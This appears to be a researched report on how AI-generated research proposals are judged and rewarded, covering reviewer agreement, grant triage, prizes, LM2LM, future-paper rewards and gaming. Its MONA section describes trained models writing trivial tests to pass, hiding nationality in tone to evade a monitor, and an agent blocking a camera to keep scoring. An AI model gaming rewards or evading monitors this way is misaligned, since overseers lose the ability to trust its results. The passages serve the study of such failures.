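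The agreement between reviewers also gives a rough estimate of their accuracy. If their errors are independent, two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24 each correlate at √0.24, or 0.49, with the average score of an unlimited number of reviewers. By the same reasoning, the model's correlation with that average is about 0.38. Picking from 100 applications, one reviewer would then gain 1.2 standard deviations and the model about 0.95. The model's estimated correlation is higher than its raw figure of 0.26, but it measures accuracy only if the reviewers' shared opinion is the right measure of quality. If reviewers all undervalue unusual work, a model that agrees with them also undervalues it.

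*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reported similar results from an earlier test on 1994 applications for Swedish medical fellowships. The highest correlation between the models' scores and the experts' was 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between reviewers, and the models reached it using only titles and summaries. Both studies used modest-sized models that anyone can download, which keeps applications confidential, but stronger models might do better.

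### One judge or several

Averaging several judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. If each has a correlation of r with quality and any two have a correlation of c with each other, the average of k judges has a correlation of

r · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

For the grant reviewers, this gives 0.49 for one reviewer, 0.70 for three and 0.87 for ten. Scoring repeatedly with the same model helps much less. Gemma's correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.24 with five scores per application and 0.26 with ten, because a model that misreads an application once will often misread it again. If several AI judges each had a correlation of 0.38 with quality and 0.8 with each other, combining them could not raise the correlation with quality above about 0.42, however many there were.

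Thelwall and colleagues suggest that a model might replace one of the human reviewers. With their figures, replacing one of three reviewers would lower the correlation with the wider verdict from 0.70 to about 0.66. Dropping the third reviewer without a replacement would lower it to 0.62, so the model would make up about half of the loss.

A sponsor must also choose between scoring proposals one at a time and comparing them in pairs. Language models' absolute scores are hard to use directly. On a six-point scale, the grant reviewers' average scores were 4.1 to 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, while Gemma's were 4.6 to 4.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. A fixed pass mark of 4.5 would therefore let through most of the applications that Gemma scored, but a ranking doesn't depend on how high its scores are overall.

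Comparing proposals in pairs removes the effect of some judges scoring more generously than others, but it doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. AI judges favored AI-generated research questions over human ones more strongly when they saw the two side by side. In tests by Xin and colleagues, general reward models that compared pairs of ideas did no better than those that scored ideas one at a time. IdeaReward was trained on pairs but scores each idea separately.

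The methods also differ in how many judgments they require. Scoring each of 100 proposals once takes 100 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. A knockout tournament needs only 99, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the best proposal. Even if the best of 128 proposals had a 70% chance of winning each match, it would survive all seven rounds only 8% of the time. A sensible compromise is to score every proposal once and then compare only the leaders. The sponsor still has to judge whether the winner is worth carrying out, because a ranking only compares it with the other proposals.

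### Selecting hypotheses that turn out to be true

Reviewers' judgments and citations are both substitutes for knowing whether a hypothesis is true. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) instead used hypotheses they could check exactly. One set concerned small neural networks for recognizing images, for which a public table gives the accuracy of every possible design. A typical hypothesis was that a certain change helps more when another part of the network has a particular setting. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses, 198 were true.

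Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, proposed hypotheses in two ways. It either wrote ten in one request, or drafted 30 and then chose ten of them in a second request, without seeing any results. Selecting from 30 drafts raised the share of true hypotheses from 79% to 83%. Only 11% of all possible hypotheses were true, so most of the improvement over random choice came from the knowledge Sonnet used to write the hypotheses, before it selected any.

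The gain was clearer for hypotheses that other models rated unlikely. Yang and Shi had a panel of models estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be true, then adjusted the estimates to match how often such hypotheses were true. If the adjusted estimates imply that six of ten hypotheses are true and eight are, the excess is two. In a test with a preregistered design and criteria, selection raised this excess by 1.77 hypotheses per run over the direct procedure. Selection also beat a random choice from the same drafts by 1.55, so the benefit didn't come only from writing a longer list.

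This is good evidence that a model can usefully select from its own proposals, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 90% interval is 0.38 to 3.30 after accounting for repeated hypotheses. The procedure also used at least three times as much text as the direct one.

Nobody knows why the procedure worked, either. The researchers told Sonnet to keep hypotheses that it believed but expected other models to doubt. But when they asked it separately how likely the hypotheses were, it rated only 27% of those it had kept as at least 55% likely, compared with 45% of those it had discarded. Developers who copy the procedure should therefore test it on new problems instead of relying on the wording of the instruction.

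### More proposals than anyone can read

Funders now face the same problem as a developer with a large pool of proposals. The European Research Council (ERC) offers Starting Grants of about €1.5 million to early-career researchers. The latest round drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the number of grants will drop from 421 to 373. The success rate should therefore fall from 8.8% to about 4.8%. Even with 421 grants, it would have fallen to 5.5%, so most of the decline comes from the extra applications.

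The cause of the rise is in dispute. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) lists AI writing tools, changes in where applicants come from and a wider eligibility window. Researchers used to be able to apply two to seven years after their doctorate, and can now apply zero to ten years after it. The wider window could explain the whole increase if each year had the same number of doctoral graduates and the newly eligible were 60% as likely to apply as the others.

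It can't explain the increases of 13% and 22% in the two previous rounds, though. The Brussels Times also reports that applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026.

Other funders have seen similar growth. Applications to 12 funders rose by 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*. The timing suggests that AI contributed but doesn't show how much. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to the UK's main public funder rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. The drop in grants may itself lead people to apply more often.

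RoRI also argues that AI improves the weakest applications but not the best. This would raise the average quality but make selection harder, because applications would differ less in quality while reviewers' errors stayed the same size.

### The call that let AI reject half the applicants

CRANE, a UK cybersecurity research network, responded to the volume of applications by using AI to screen them first. Its *Call for Proposals* (2026) offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before any person read them. Academics objected, and ten days later Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would reassess all the applications.

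The noisy-selection model suggests why such a deep cut is risky. A judge with a correlation of 0.26 who rejects the lower-scoring half will reject about 29% of the applications that truly belong in the top 5%. Rejecting only the bottom tenth loses about 3% of them. CRANE's tool may have been more or less accurate than this, but any modestly accurate tool is safer for removing a few very weak applications than for making deep cuts.

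The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses an AI system to flag grant applications for rejection and has people check the flagged ones. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the system flagged 122 of 714 biomedical applications in one round, and two human reviewers reinstated 46 of them (38%). To learn whether this check improves the final selection, a funder would need to track how many reinstated applications win grants.

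Other funders are more cautious. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to ask AI for any assessment of merit. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) plans to first compare an AI's verdicts on past applications with people's decisions. That is a good way to find the AI's errors before they affect applicants, although past decisions contain errors too.

### Entry limits, fees, stages and lotteries

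Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and can support 50. Scores from a careful review correlate 0.7 with quality, like the average of three reviewers above, and scores from a quick screen correlate 0.26. The table shows the average quality of the funded projects, in standard deviations above the average application.

| Rule | Careful reviews | Quality of funded projects |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything and fund the top 50 | 1,000 | 1.44 |
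| Exclude half at random, then review the rest | 500 | 1.23 |
| Exclude half by the quick screen, then review the rest | 500 | 1.40 |
| Review everything, then draw 50 from the top 100 | 1,000 | 1.23 |
| Draw 50 from all the applications | 0 | 0 |

Staged review works well here because the quick screen halves the work and lowers the average result by only 0.04. The screen rejects some excellent applications, but it also gives the funder a second opinion, with different errors from those of the careful reviewers. If both made the same mistakes, the result would be worse. The average also doesn't reflect the unfairness to people whose excellent applications nobody read, so it makes sense to have a person check the rejections.

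An entry limit moves the first stage of selection to whoever submits the entries. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes how UKRI has let each research organization submit only one application to some calls. If the organization chooses at random, the result resembles the second row of the table. If it chooses with some skill, the result resembles the third. Salmon notes two hazards identified by an earlier review of UK funding: organizations take on the work of choosing, and they may choose less well than the funder.

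In April 2026, the ERC announced longer bans on reapplying after a rejection. Times Higher Education's *More than 1,000 scientists urge ERC to reverse resubmission rule* reported that just over 1,000 researchers signed a letter of protest within three days. By the end of the month, the council had withdrawn the new rules for individual grants and kept some of them for team grants, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*. Such bans rely on the earlier rejection being right, but rejections are often wrong when reviewers agree as weakly as those in the UK study.

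In theory, a fee discourages applications with little chance of success. Someone with a 4.8% chance of a €1.5 million grant has an expected award of €72,000, so a €500 fee would hardly matter to them, though it would matter to someone who submits 50 AI-written applications in the hope that one gets through. But a fee also excludes people who can't afford it. Refunding it to everyone who passes a minimum standard would reduce that problem but not remove it.

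Funders can also require applicants to review each other's applications. This is called distributed peer review, and it means the number of reviewers grows with the number of applicants. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* reports that a pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%. Applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, so the funder should never let two people who are competing directly for the same grant review each other.

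A partial lottery, which draws the winners at random from the applications that pass a review, lowers the quality of the winners most when the judges are good. It lowers the average by 0.21 in the table, but would lower it by 0.08 with a judge whose correlation is only 0.26. A lottery is therefore most defensible where reviewers can't tell the leading applications apart, which critics say is already the case at the ERC. It saves panels from arguing over tiny differences, but it doesn't reduce the initial reviewing.

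A lottery also changes what people submit. Once an application is good enough for the draw, improving it doesn't raise the applicant's chance of winning, but submitting another one does. When AI can write acceptable applications almost for free, a funder that uses a lottery also needs an entry limit or a fee.

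## Should proposals be judged on paper or by results?

A grant funder picks an application before anyone has done the work, and loses the money if the project fails. The sponsor of an inducement prize instead announces a target, such as a working device, and pays whoever reaches it. The sponsor doesn't have to guess which plan will work, but must define success in advance and persuade people to work at their own risk.

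Rewarding AI-generated proposals based on a judge's score is like funding grants, while rewarding the results of carrying them out is closer to offering an inducement prize.

### What inducement prizes require

In 1714, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding a ship's longitude at sea. To earn the full sum, the method had to be accurate to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. One possibility was a clock that kept the time of the home port, which a navigator could compare with local noon. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so half a degree takes two minutes. On a six-week voyage, the clock therefore had to gain or lose less than three seconds a day.

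The clockmaker John Harrison built a large watch that did much better. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, its error was about 39 seconds, a third of what the rules allowed. But the law also required a method to be "practicable and useful at sea", and the prize commissioners doubted that a single watch that had taken years to build met that condition. One commissioner, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, favored a rival method based on the position of the moon. The commissioners paid half the money once Harrison had explained how the watch worked, and held back the rest until other makers could copy it. Parliament paid him most of the remainder in 1773, when he was 80.

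The worst of the dispute was over copying, which the target left vague even though it was exact about accuracy. A developer who rewards measured results can avoid a similar problem by deciding beforehand how many times an experiment must succeed and who will repeat it.

The Netflix Prize had a much clearer target. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings with an error at least 10% lower than its own system's. A computer checked the entries against ratings the teams couldn't see. The public leaderboard used only half of these ratings and the final decision used the other half, so a team couldn't win by repeatedly adjusting its program to the leaderboard. Two teams reached the target in 2009 with the same final score, and the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier won.

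Netflix never adopted the winning system. It explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work, and by then many customers were streaming films instead of renting DVDs by post. It did use two algorithms from the team that had won a $50,000 interim prize in 2007. The target measured only accuracy, so teams had no reason to keep their programs simple or cheap to run, and the winner combined hundreds of models. An execution reward that counts only accuracy would likewise give a generator no reason to propose simple programs.

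The Royal Agricultural Society of England sometimes made cost a criterion for its prizes. In 1858, John Fowler won its £500 prize for a steam plough that was an economical substitute for existing ways of turning the soil. Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the society's competitions from 1839 to 1939 in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012). They found that prizes drew many more entries and improved the quality of patents in the same fields, and that medals mattered more than money.

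Sponsors often offer prizes in fields that are already advancing, which makes a prize look more effective than it is. The society avoided this for part of the period by rotating its prize categories on a fixed schedule, and the effect on patents was especially clear under that schedule. The researchers also found that the effect didn't come merely from inventors moving from one field to another.

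Inventors who lost could still sell their ploughs and recover some of what they had spent. Harrison had no comparable market for his early clocks, but from 1737 the commissioners gave him advances, which worked like grants. He might not have continued for decades without them. Most inducement prizes leave the cost of failure to the entrants, which is a large part of their appeal to sponsors. By rough estimates, large prizes attract private money worth 2 to 50 times the prize.

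The main financial advantage of a prize is that the sponsor pays only for success. An execution reward lacks this advantage because a generator has no money of its own and the developer must pay for failed experiments too. It still has the main difficulty of a prize, which is defining the target.

### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

Judging proposals on paper is cheaper, but it can favor the wrong ideas. In an earlier study, experts rated research ideas from an AI system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the AI ideas kept that advantage when they were carried out.

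Forty-three recruited researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. Researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each spent about 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code from 1 to 10.

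| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on each of the four measures. The human ideas stayed about the same on three and lost 0.6 points on the fourth, the overall score. The difference between the two groups' losses was statistically significant on all four measures.

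The experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't show that they ended up worse than the human ideas. When Si and colleagues counted each idea once, none of the differences in the final scores was significant. Most were significant when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but several reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

Before the ideas were tested, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the tests, reviewers could see whether the method had improved anything, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had rarely mentioned before.

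Some AI ideas also called for more than the researchers could deliver. One included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and reviewers singled out that study as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money. A reviewer then criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas but for no human ideas. Leaving out these six didn't change the conclusions, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the drop.

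Scores before execution also poorly predicted scores afterwards. The correlation was weak on most measures and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas. A generator trained on the experts' excitement might therefore have learned to write more ideas that disappointed once executed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may propose ideas that hold up better. Repeating the test would be expensive, though, because each project cost about $2,700 in pay alone. At that price, a training run with thousands of proposals can't use rewards based on results.

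### Predicting results and auditing the predictions

Running only a few proposals and predicting the results of the rest takes fewer resources than running them all. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LM2LM, a method that does this for proposals to improve the training of small language models. Each task specifies a model, an amount of training and a standard training recipe. A proposal changes the recipe, for example by altering the learning rate or the model's architecture. Its gain is how much it reduces the model's prediction error compared with the standard recipe.

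The method has five steps:

1. The generator, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, reads a task with the results of up to eight earlier experiments, and writes eight proposals.
2. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, predicts the gain from each proposal. Nobody trains this predictor. It works from a list of real experiments and their results, which has 100 entries at the start.
3. The system turns the predictions into rewards. It divides each one by a typical spread for the task, so that tasks with large gains don't dominate, and caps the result at 6 in either direction. It then adds a diversity bonus and penalizes repeats.
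4. Group-relative training updates the generator with these rewards, without dividing by the standard deviation.
5. After 16, 40 and 64 of the 96 training steps, the developers run 31, 38 and 31 of the generator's top-rated new proposals. They add the measured results to the predictor's list, which ends with 200 real experiments.

The diversity bonus depends on a proposal's rarity, which is 1/n if n valid proposals in the group make the same kind of change. To calculate the bonus, the system standardizes the rarities within the group, then multiplies them by the standard deviation of the predicted rewards and by 0.3. In this example, three proposals change the learning rate and one changes the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to each other.

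| Proposal | Predicted reward | Rarity | Bonus | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, first version | 3 | 1/3 | −0.12 | 2.88 |
| Learning rate, second version | 2 | 1/3 | −0.12 | 1.88 |
| Learning rate, third version | 1 | 1/3 | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| Attention | 2 | 1 | +0.37 | 2.37 |

The bonus ranks the attention proposal above an equally promising change to the learning rate, but not above the best one. In a group of eight, the bonus can't exceed about 0.8 standard deviations of the predicted rewards, so it mostly changes the ranking of proposals whose predicted rewards are close.

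A proposal that repeats an earlier experiment, or the standard recipe, gets one point less than the worst valid proposal, here −0.12. One that nobody could implement gets −6. The system identifies repeats by comparing the settings that the proposals would change, so rewording an old proposal doesn't avoid the penalty. This check is possible because every proposal can be translated into settings for a computer program, so it wouldn't work for a proposal for a child-proof container.

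Lin and colleagues tested the trained generator on tasks it hadn't seen, running all four proposals for each starting point. The table covers ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, and gives gains in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Generator | Average gain | Best of four | Proposals that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained, shown 300 experiments | 4.04 | 16.54 | 41% |
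| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 experiments | 6.15 | 11.27 | 30% |
| Trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39% |

Training improved the best proposals as well as the average, unlike the earlier training on execution rewards alone. LM2LM also had the highest average on diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words in a flexible order. But its lead in the table comes largely from one family of models, Qwen3. Without that family, LM2LM's average gain was 4.42, compared with at most 3.09 for the alternatives. On another family, NanoChat, its proposals made results slightly worse on average.

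### Why the audits mattered

The researchers also trained a version whose predictor used only its original 100 experiments throughout. That predictor ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly after 16 steps, but only 37% after 128 steps, which is worse than chance. With audits, including a fourth round in this longer test, accuracy after 128 steps was 61%.

The two versions had trained different generators by then, and one generator might have been writing proposals that were harder to judge. Lin and colleagues therefore scored the same LM2LM proposals with both lists of experiments. Accuracy was 44% with the original list and 61% with the updated one, so the difference came from the new results. A judge's accuracy before training does not reliably predict its accuracy once a generator has trained against it.

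The predictor overrated one harmful change that no experiment in the original list had tested. The change altered how much text NanoChat models processed between updates. The predictor gave it a reward of about +1, while its measured results were worth about −1.5. Without audits, the share of NanoChat proposals that included the change rose from about 30% to 79% in 64 steps. With audits, the developers ran seven such proposals after step 16, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change −1.66, and its share fell to 8% by step 64.

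Auditing the top-rated proposals worked better than auditing random ones, with average gains of 17.06 and 10.84 for the same number of experiments. Lin and colleagues argue that errors in the top-rated proposals do the most damage because training is about to reinforce those proposals. Random audits found the NanoChat problem only in the second round, after the change had spread much further.

The size of the advantage is less certain than the reason for it. One random audit tested an unusual change to a model from the OLMo family, and the change worked. The predictor then began to reward that change elsewhere, where it mostly did harm, and the average gain on OLMo tasks fell to −6.37, versus 7.39 under top-rated audits. OLMo tasks made up 29 of the 60 test cases, so this loss alone is large enough to account for the whole difference between the two methods. Repeating the training with other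 random batches would show how much of that difference was bad luck.

LM2LM's 200 real experiments and its predictions cost $40,100, and training the generator brings the total to $56,100. That is only about 6% less than the $60,000 spent on the 300 experiments shown to the other models.

The saving over running every proposal is far larger. Lin and colleagues estimate that running 25,600 proposals would cost over $16 million at 45 hours of processor time each. That assumes an expensive task, since the 300 experiments averaged 14 hours each. At that average, the cost would be about $5 million, still some 90 times LM2LM's total.

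A grant funder could use the same rule by paying for small pilots of the applications its judges rate highest, then showing the judges the results. This would take longer. A pilot in medicine may need a year, while these experiments took less than two hours each on average, running on several processors at once.

### Rewards for anticipating later papers

Another way to avoid running experiments is to check whether researchers later published something similar. The developer chooses a cutoff date, gives the generator only earlier papers, and compares its proposals with papers that appeared afterwards.

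*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of reward to train a small model. The model reads summaries of two papers and predicts the main insight of a later paper that combined their ideas. For each pair, it makes eight attempts, and a judge model scores each one from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight. Training used about 10,300 examples from research on language processing. On later papers from eight fields, the trained model's similarity scores were 34% higher than those of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model from Google.

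The researchers used different judges for training and testing, so that the model couldn't do well merely by exploiting one judge's weaknesses. Two doctoral students also rated 60 of the insights, and the main test judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.76. A separate model that predicts citations ranked the trained model's insights above the untrained version's 68% of the time.

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored full proposals instead. Their system finds the ten most similar papers from the following year, has a judge compare each with the proposal, and keeps the highest score. They trained models on example proposals reconstructed from published papers, rather than using the score as a reward. The training raised the largest model's score by 10.6%. Experts compared its proposals with 60 reconstructed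 from real papers, preferring the model's in 25 cases, the reconstructed ones in 25, and neither in ten.

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals. One, a method of answering questions by trying several styles of reasoning, solved 50 of 100 competition maths problems. A simpler method solved 48 with about a third as many calls to the model. The difference of two problems could easily be luck, so this is weak evidence that proposals that match later papers lead to useful results.

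The main objection to these rewards is that they favor predictable ideas. An obvious extension of current work might have a 90% chance of being published within a year, which gives it an average reward of 0.9. An unusual idea that is 20 times as valuable but has only a 3% chance of appearing in that time earns an average of 0.03. Yet a sponsor gains little from the obvious proposal, because other people will do the work anyway.

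Wang and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that models trained only to match future papers would drift toward mainstream topics, and they recommend combining the score with a reward for novelty or diversity. They consider the score unsuitable as the only objective for a system meant to produce unconventional ideas.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) found that ideas that better matched later, influential papers tended to receive lower novelty scores from a language model (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never materialize. The correlation would also appear if matching penalized ideas that really are novel, and it can't distinguish between the two explanations on its own.

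Vague proposals can also score well. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models for five ideas about a topic and looked for matches in papers from roughly the next four months. With a summary of recent work, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, had at least one match 95% of the time, compared with 76% for the stronger GPT-4.1. The small model's ideas were broader, and broad ideas match more papers, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of its lead this explained. They also note that an unmatched idea may appear in a later paper.

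Requiring a precise match would reduce this problem, but it would probably make rewards very rare. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help models need to reach the idea of a specific later paper. The model asks multiple-choice questions and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model with access to the paper picks the right answer, which counts as −log₂ p bits of help if the first model gave it probability p. An answer given a 50% probability counts as one bit, and one given 25% counts as two.

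The best single model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of help to reach such an idea. This means its chance of reaching one without help is at least about one in 10²¹. Such a low minimum helps explain why training on later papers relies on partial credit for similarity, which a generator can earn just by staying close to a popular topic.

Wen and colleagues use the number of bits to evaluate models, not to train them. A developer could adapt it for training by giving more credit for matching papers that were hard to guess. That would reduce the advantage of obvious ideas, but a good idea that nobody published would still receive no credit.

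### Rewarding outcomes or approval

Judging proposals by results has a clear advantage over judging them on paper, because a persuasive proposal earns nothing if its experiment fails. But rewarding results can teach a model to achieve them in ways that the people or models supervising it would not accept. The risk is greater when the model takes several steps and an early step influences how the result is measured.

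Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to limit this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for all the later rewards it leads to. Their method, MONA, removes the later rewards. In their place, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be, before anyone observes the outcome:

credit in ordinary training = reward now + later rewards

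credit under MONA = reward now + overseer's estimate of future usefulness

The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training considers only the current step, while the overseer thinks ahead.

MONA might apply to proposals as follows. A generator writes a proposal and also chooses the test that will decide whether it worked. An easy test leads to a later reward of 0.9, and a demanding one leads to 0.4. The overseer can't tell which test is easier and gives both an estimate of 0.8. Ordinary training that adds this estimate to the later reward credits the easy test with 1.7 and the demanding one with 1.2, so the generator learns to choose easy tests. Under MONA, both get only the 0.8, so training favors neither test, and the gaming is prevented even though the overseer didn't notice it.

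The first experiment in *MONA* was very similar. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its rewards rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Training with MONA led to lower rewards but better programs.

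In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model stopped mentioning it but conveyed it through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

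The third was a simple grid game in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. Agents trained to maximize reward over enough future steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a second model finish the task, without training it further, and used the results in place of the overseer's estimate. The first model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because this still influenced the second model's decisions.

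LM2LM falls between the two approaches. Its generator earns rewards for predicted gains, but the predictor learns from audits that measure the results of the generator's own proposals. These audits can correct the predictor's mistakes about what the measurement will show, but they can't correct flaws in the measurement itself. If a type of proposal exploited such a flaw, an audit would record a large gain and the predictor would start to reward it. Lin and colleagues limit this risk by holding the data, the amount of training and the evaluation constant, so a proposal can't change how they measure its success.

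A model trained with MONA generally earns less measured reward, and it can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In research, the equivalent would be missing out on an experiment that would have worked because every reviewer dismissed it. In early 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect most gaming and correct the reward.

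It also doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write a program that recognized the test questions and returned the expected answers. A model still has an incentive to make the overseer overestimate its actions, and Farquhar and colleagues note that letting it explain why an action is a good idea can make overestimation more likely. This is a serious limitation for proposals, which consist largely of such explanations.

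One partial remedy is to remove persuasive language before judging. *TIGER* (2026) describes a generator trained to suit a particular researcher's taste. A separate model rewrites each idea in neutral words before the reward model scores it, so persuasive wording alone doesn't raise the reward. A quality judge also deducts points for invented gaps in earlier research and for expected results presented as established facts.

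However, neutral wording doesn't remove a persuasive promise. The plan to recruit native speakers would still have been in the rewritten proposal, and reviewers would presumably still have liked it. A judge could instead ask what the proposal would be worth if its most expensive step proved impossible.

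## How do entrants and AI generators game the judging?

A proposal that promises an experiment nobody can afford may earn a higher score without being a better proposal. This is gaming, and people did it long before AI. Applicants for grants and prizes have four main ways of doing it. They appeal to judges' taste for confident writing, satisfy the wording of a criterion but not its purpose, use repeated scores to adapt to one particular test, or vote strategically when rivals choose the winner. (Entrants who all slack together also take advantage of the rules, but they don't mislead the sponsor about which entry is best.)

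### Confident writing in grant applications

Words such as "unique", "revolutionary" and "fundamental" made up about 6,000 of every million words in funded NIH applications in 1985, and 13,000 in 2020. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined how often 139 such words appeared in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. A one-percentage-point increase in their share of the text was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after adjustment for the applicant's record and other factors.

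One percentage point is a lot, because promotional words make up only about 1% of a typical application. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a companion study of biomedical applications, reports a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. At its odds ratio of 1.47 per percentage point, a 0.4-point increase would be associated with a rise in the chance of funding from about 17% to just under 20%. Funded and rejected applications differed by only 0.04 points on average, or about one word in 2,800.

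Some promotional language may not be gaming, since people with better ideas may have more reason to call them unique. Applications with more promotional words also combined earlier research in more unusual ways, and the resulting papers appeared in journals with higher citation rates. But unusual combinations had no clear association with funding, so this kind of novelty can't explain why promotional applications did better. Neither study had human reviewers score the same application with and without the words.

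Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that superficially rewording a paper's abstract could raise two AI reviewers' ratings by 1.31 and 0.88 points out of 10.

### Meeting the wording of a criterion

In June 2014, the University of Reading held a contest in London for programs that imitate people in typed conversation. To pass, a program had to convince more than 30% of the judges that it was human after five-minute chats. One called Eugene Goostman convinced 33%. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute its strange answers to his age or limited English.

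The program met the criterion as written, but largely by lowering the judges' expectations. A criterion for research plans can fail in the same way. If it gives a point for mentioning a control group, a plan with an irrelevant control group earns the same point as a plan with a good one.

### Adapting to repeated scores

The ImageNet contest for image recognition let teams test their programs on its server twice a week. Its organisers found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in less than six months, and asked the team to stay away for a year. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, against 4.82% for Google.

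Part of that lead could have come from choosing the luckiest submission. With 100,000 test images and an error rate near 4.6%, chance alone gives the measured error rate a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. If chance errors were independent across programs, the top scorer among 200 equally good programs would appear about 0.18 points better than it really was. Versions of one program share most of their mistakes, so the advantage from luck was probably smaller.

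In most contests, the problem seems to be small. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. As in the Netflix Prize, a separate test set determined the winners. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, where entries adapt to the public test in ways that don't carry over to new data.

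The size of the test set probably helps explain this. Among 100 equally good programs with 90% accuracy and independent errors, the luckiest would score 2.4 points above its true accuracy on 1,000 examples, but only 0.24 points above it on 100,000. An AI judge's opinion of a few dozen proposals is much more like the small test.

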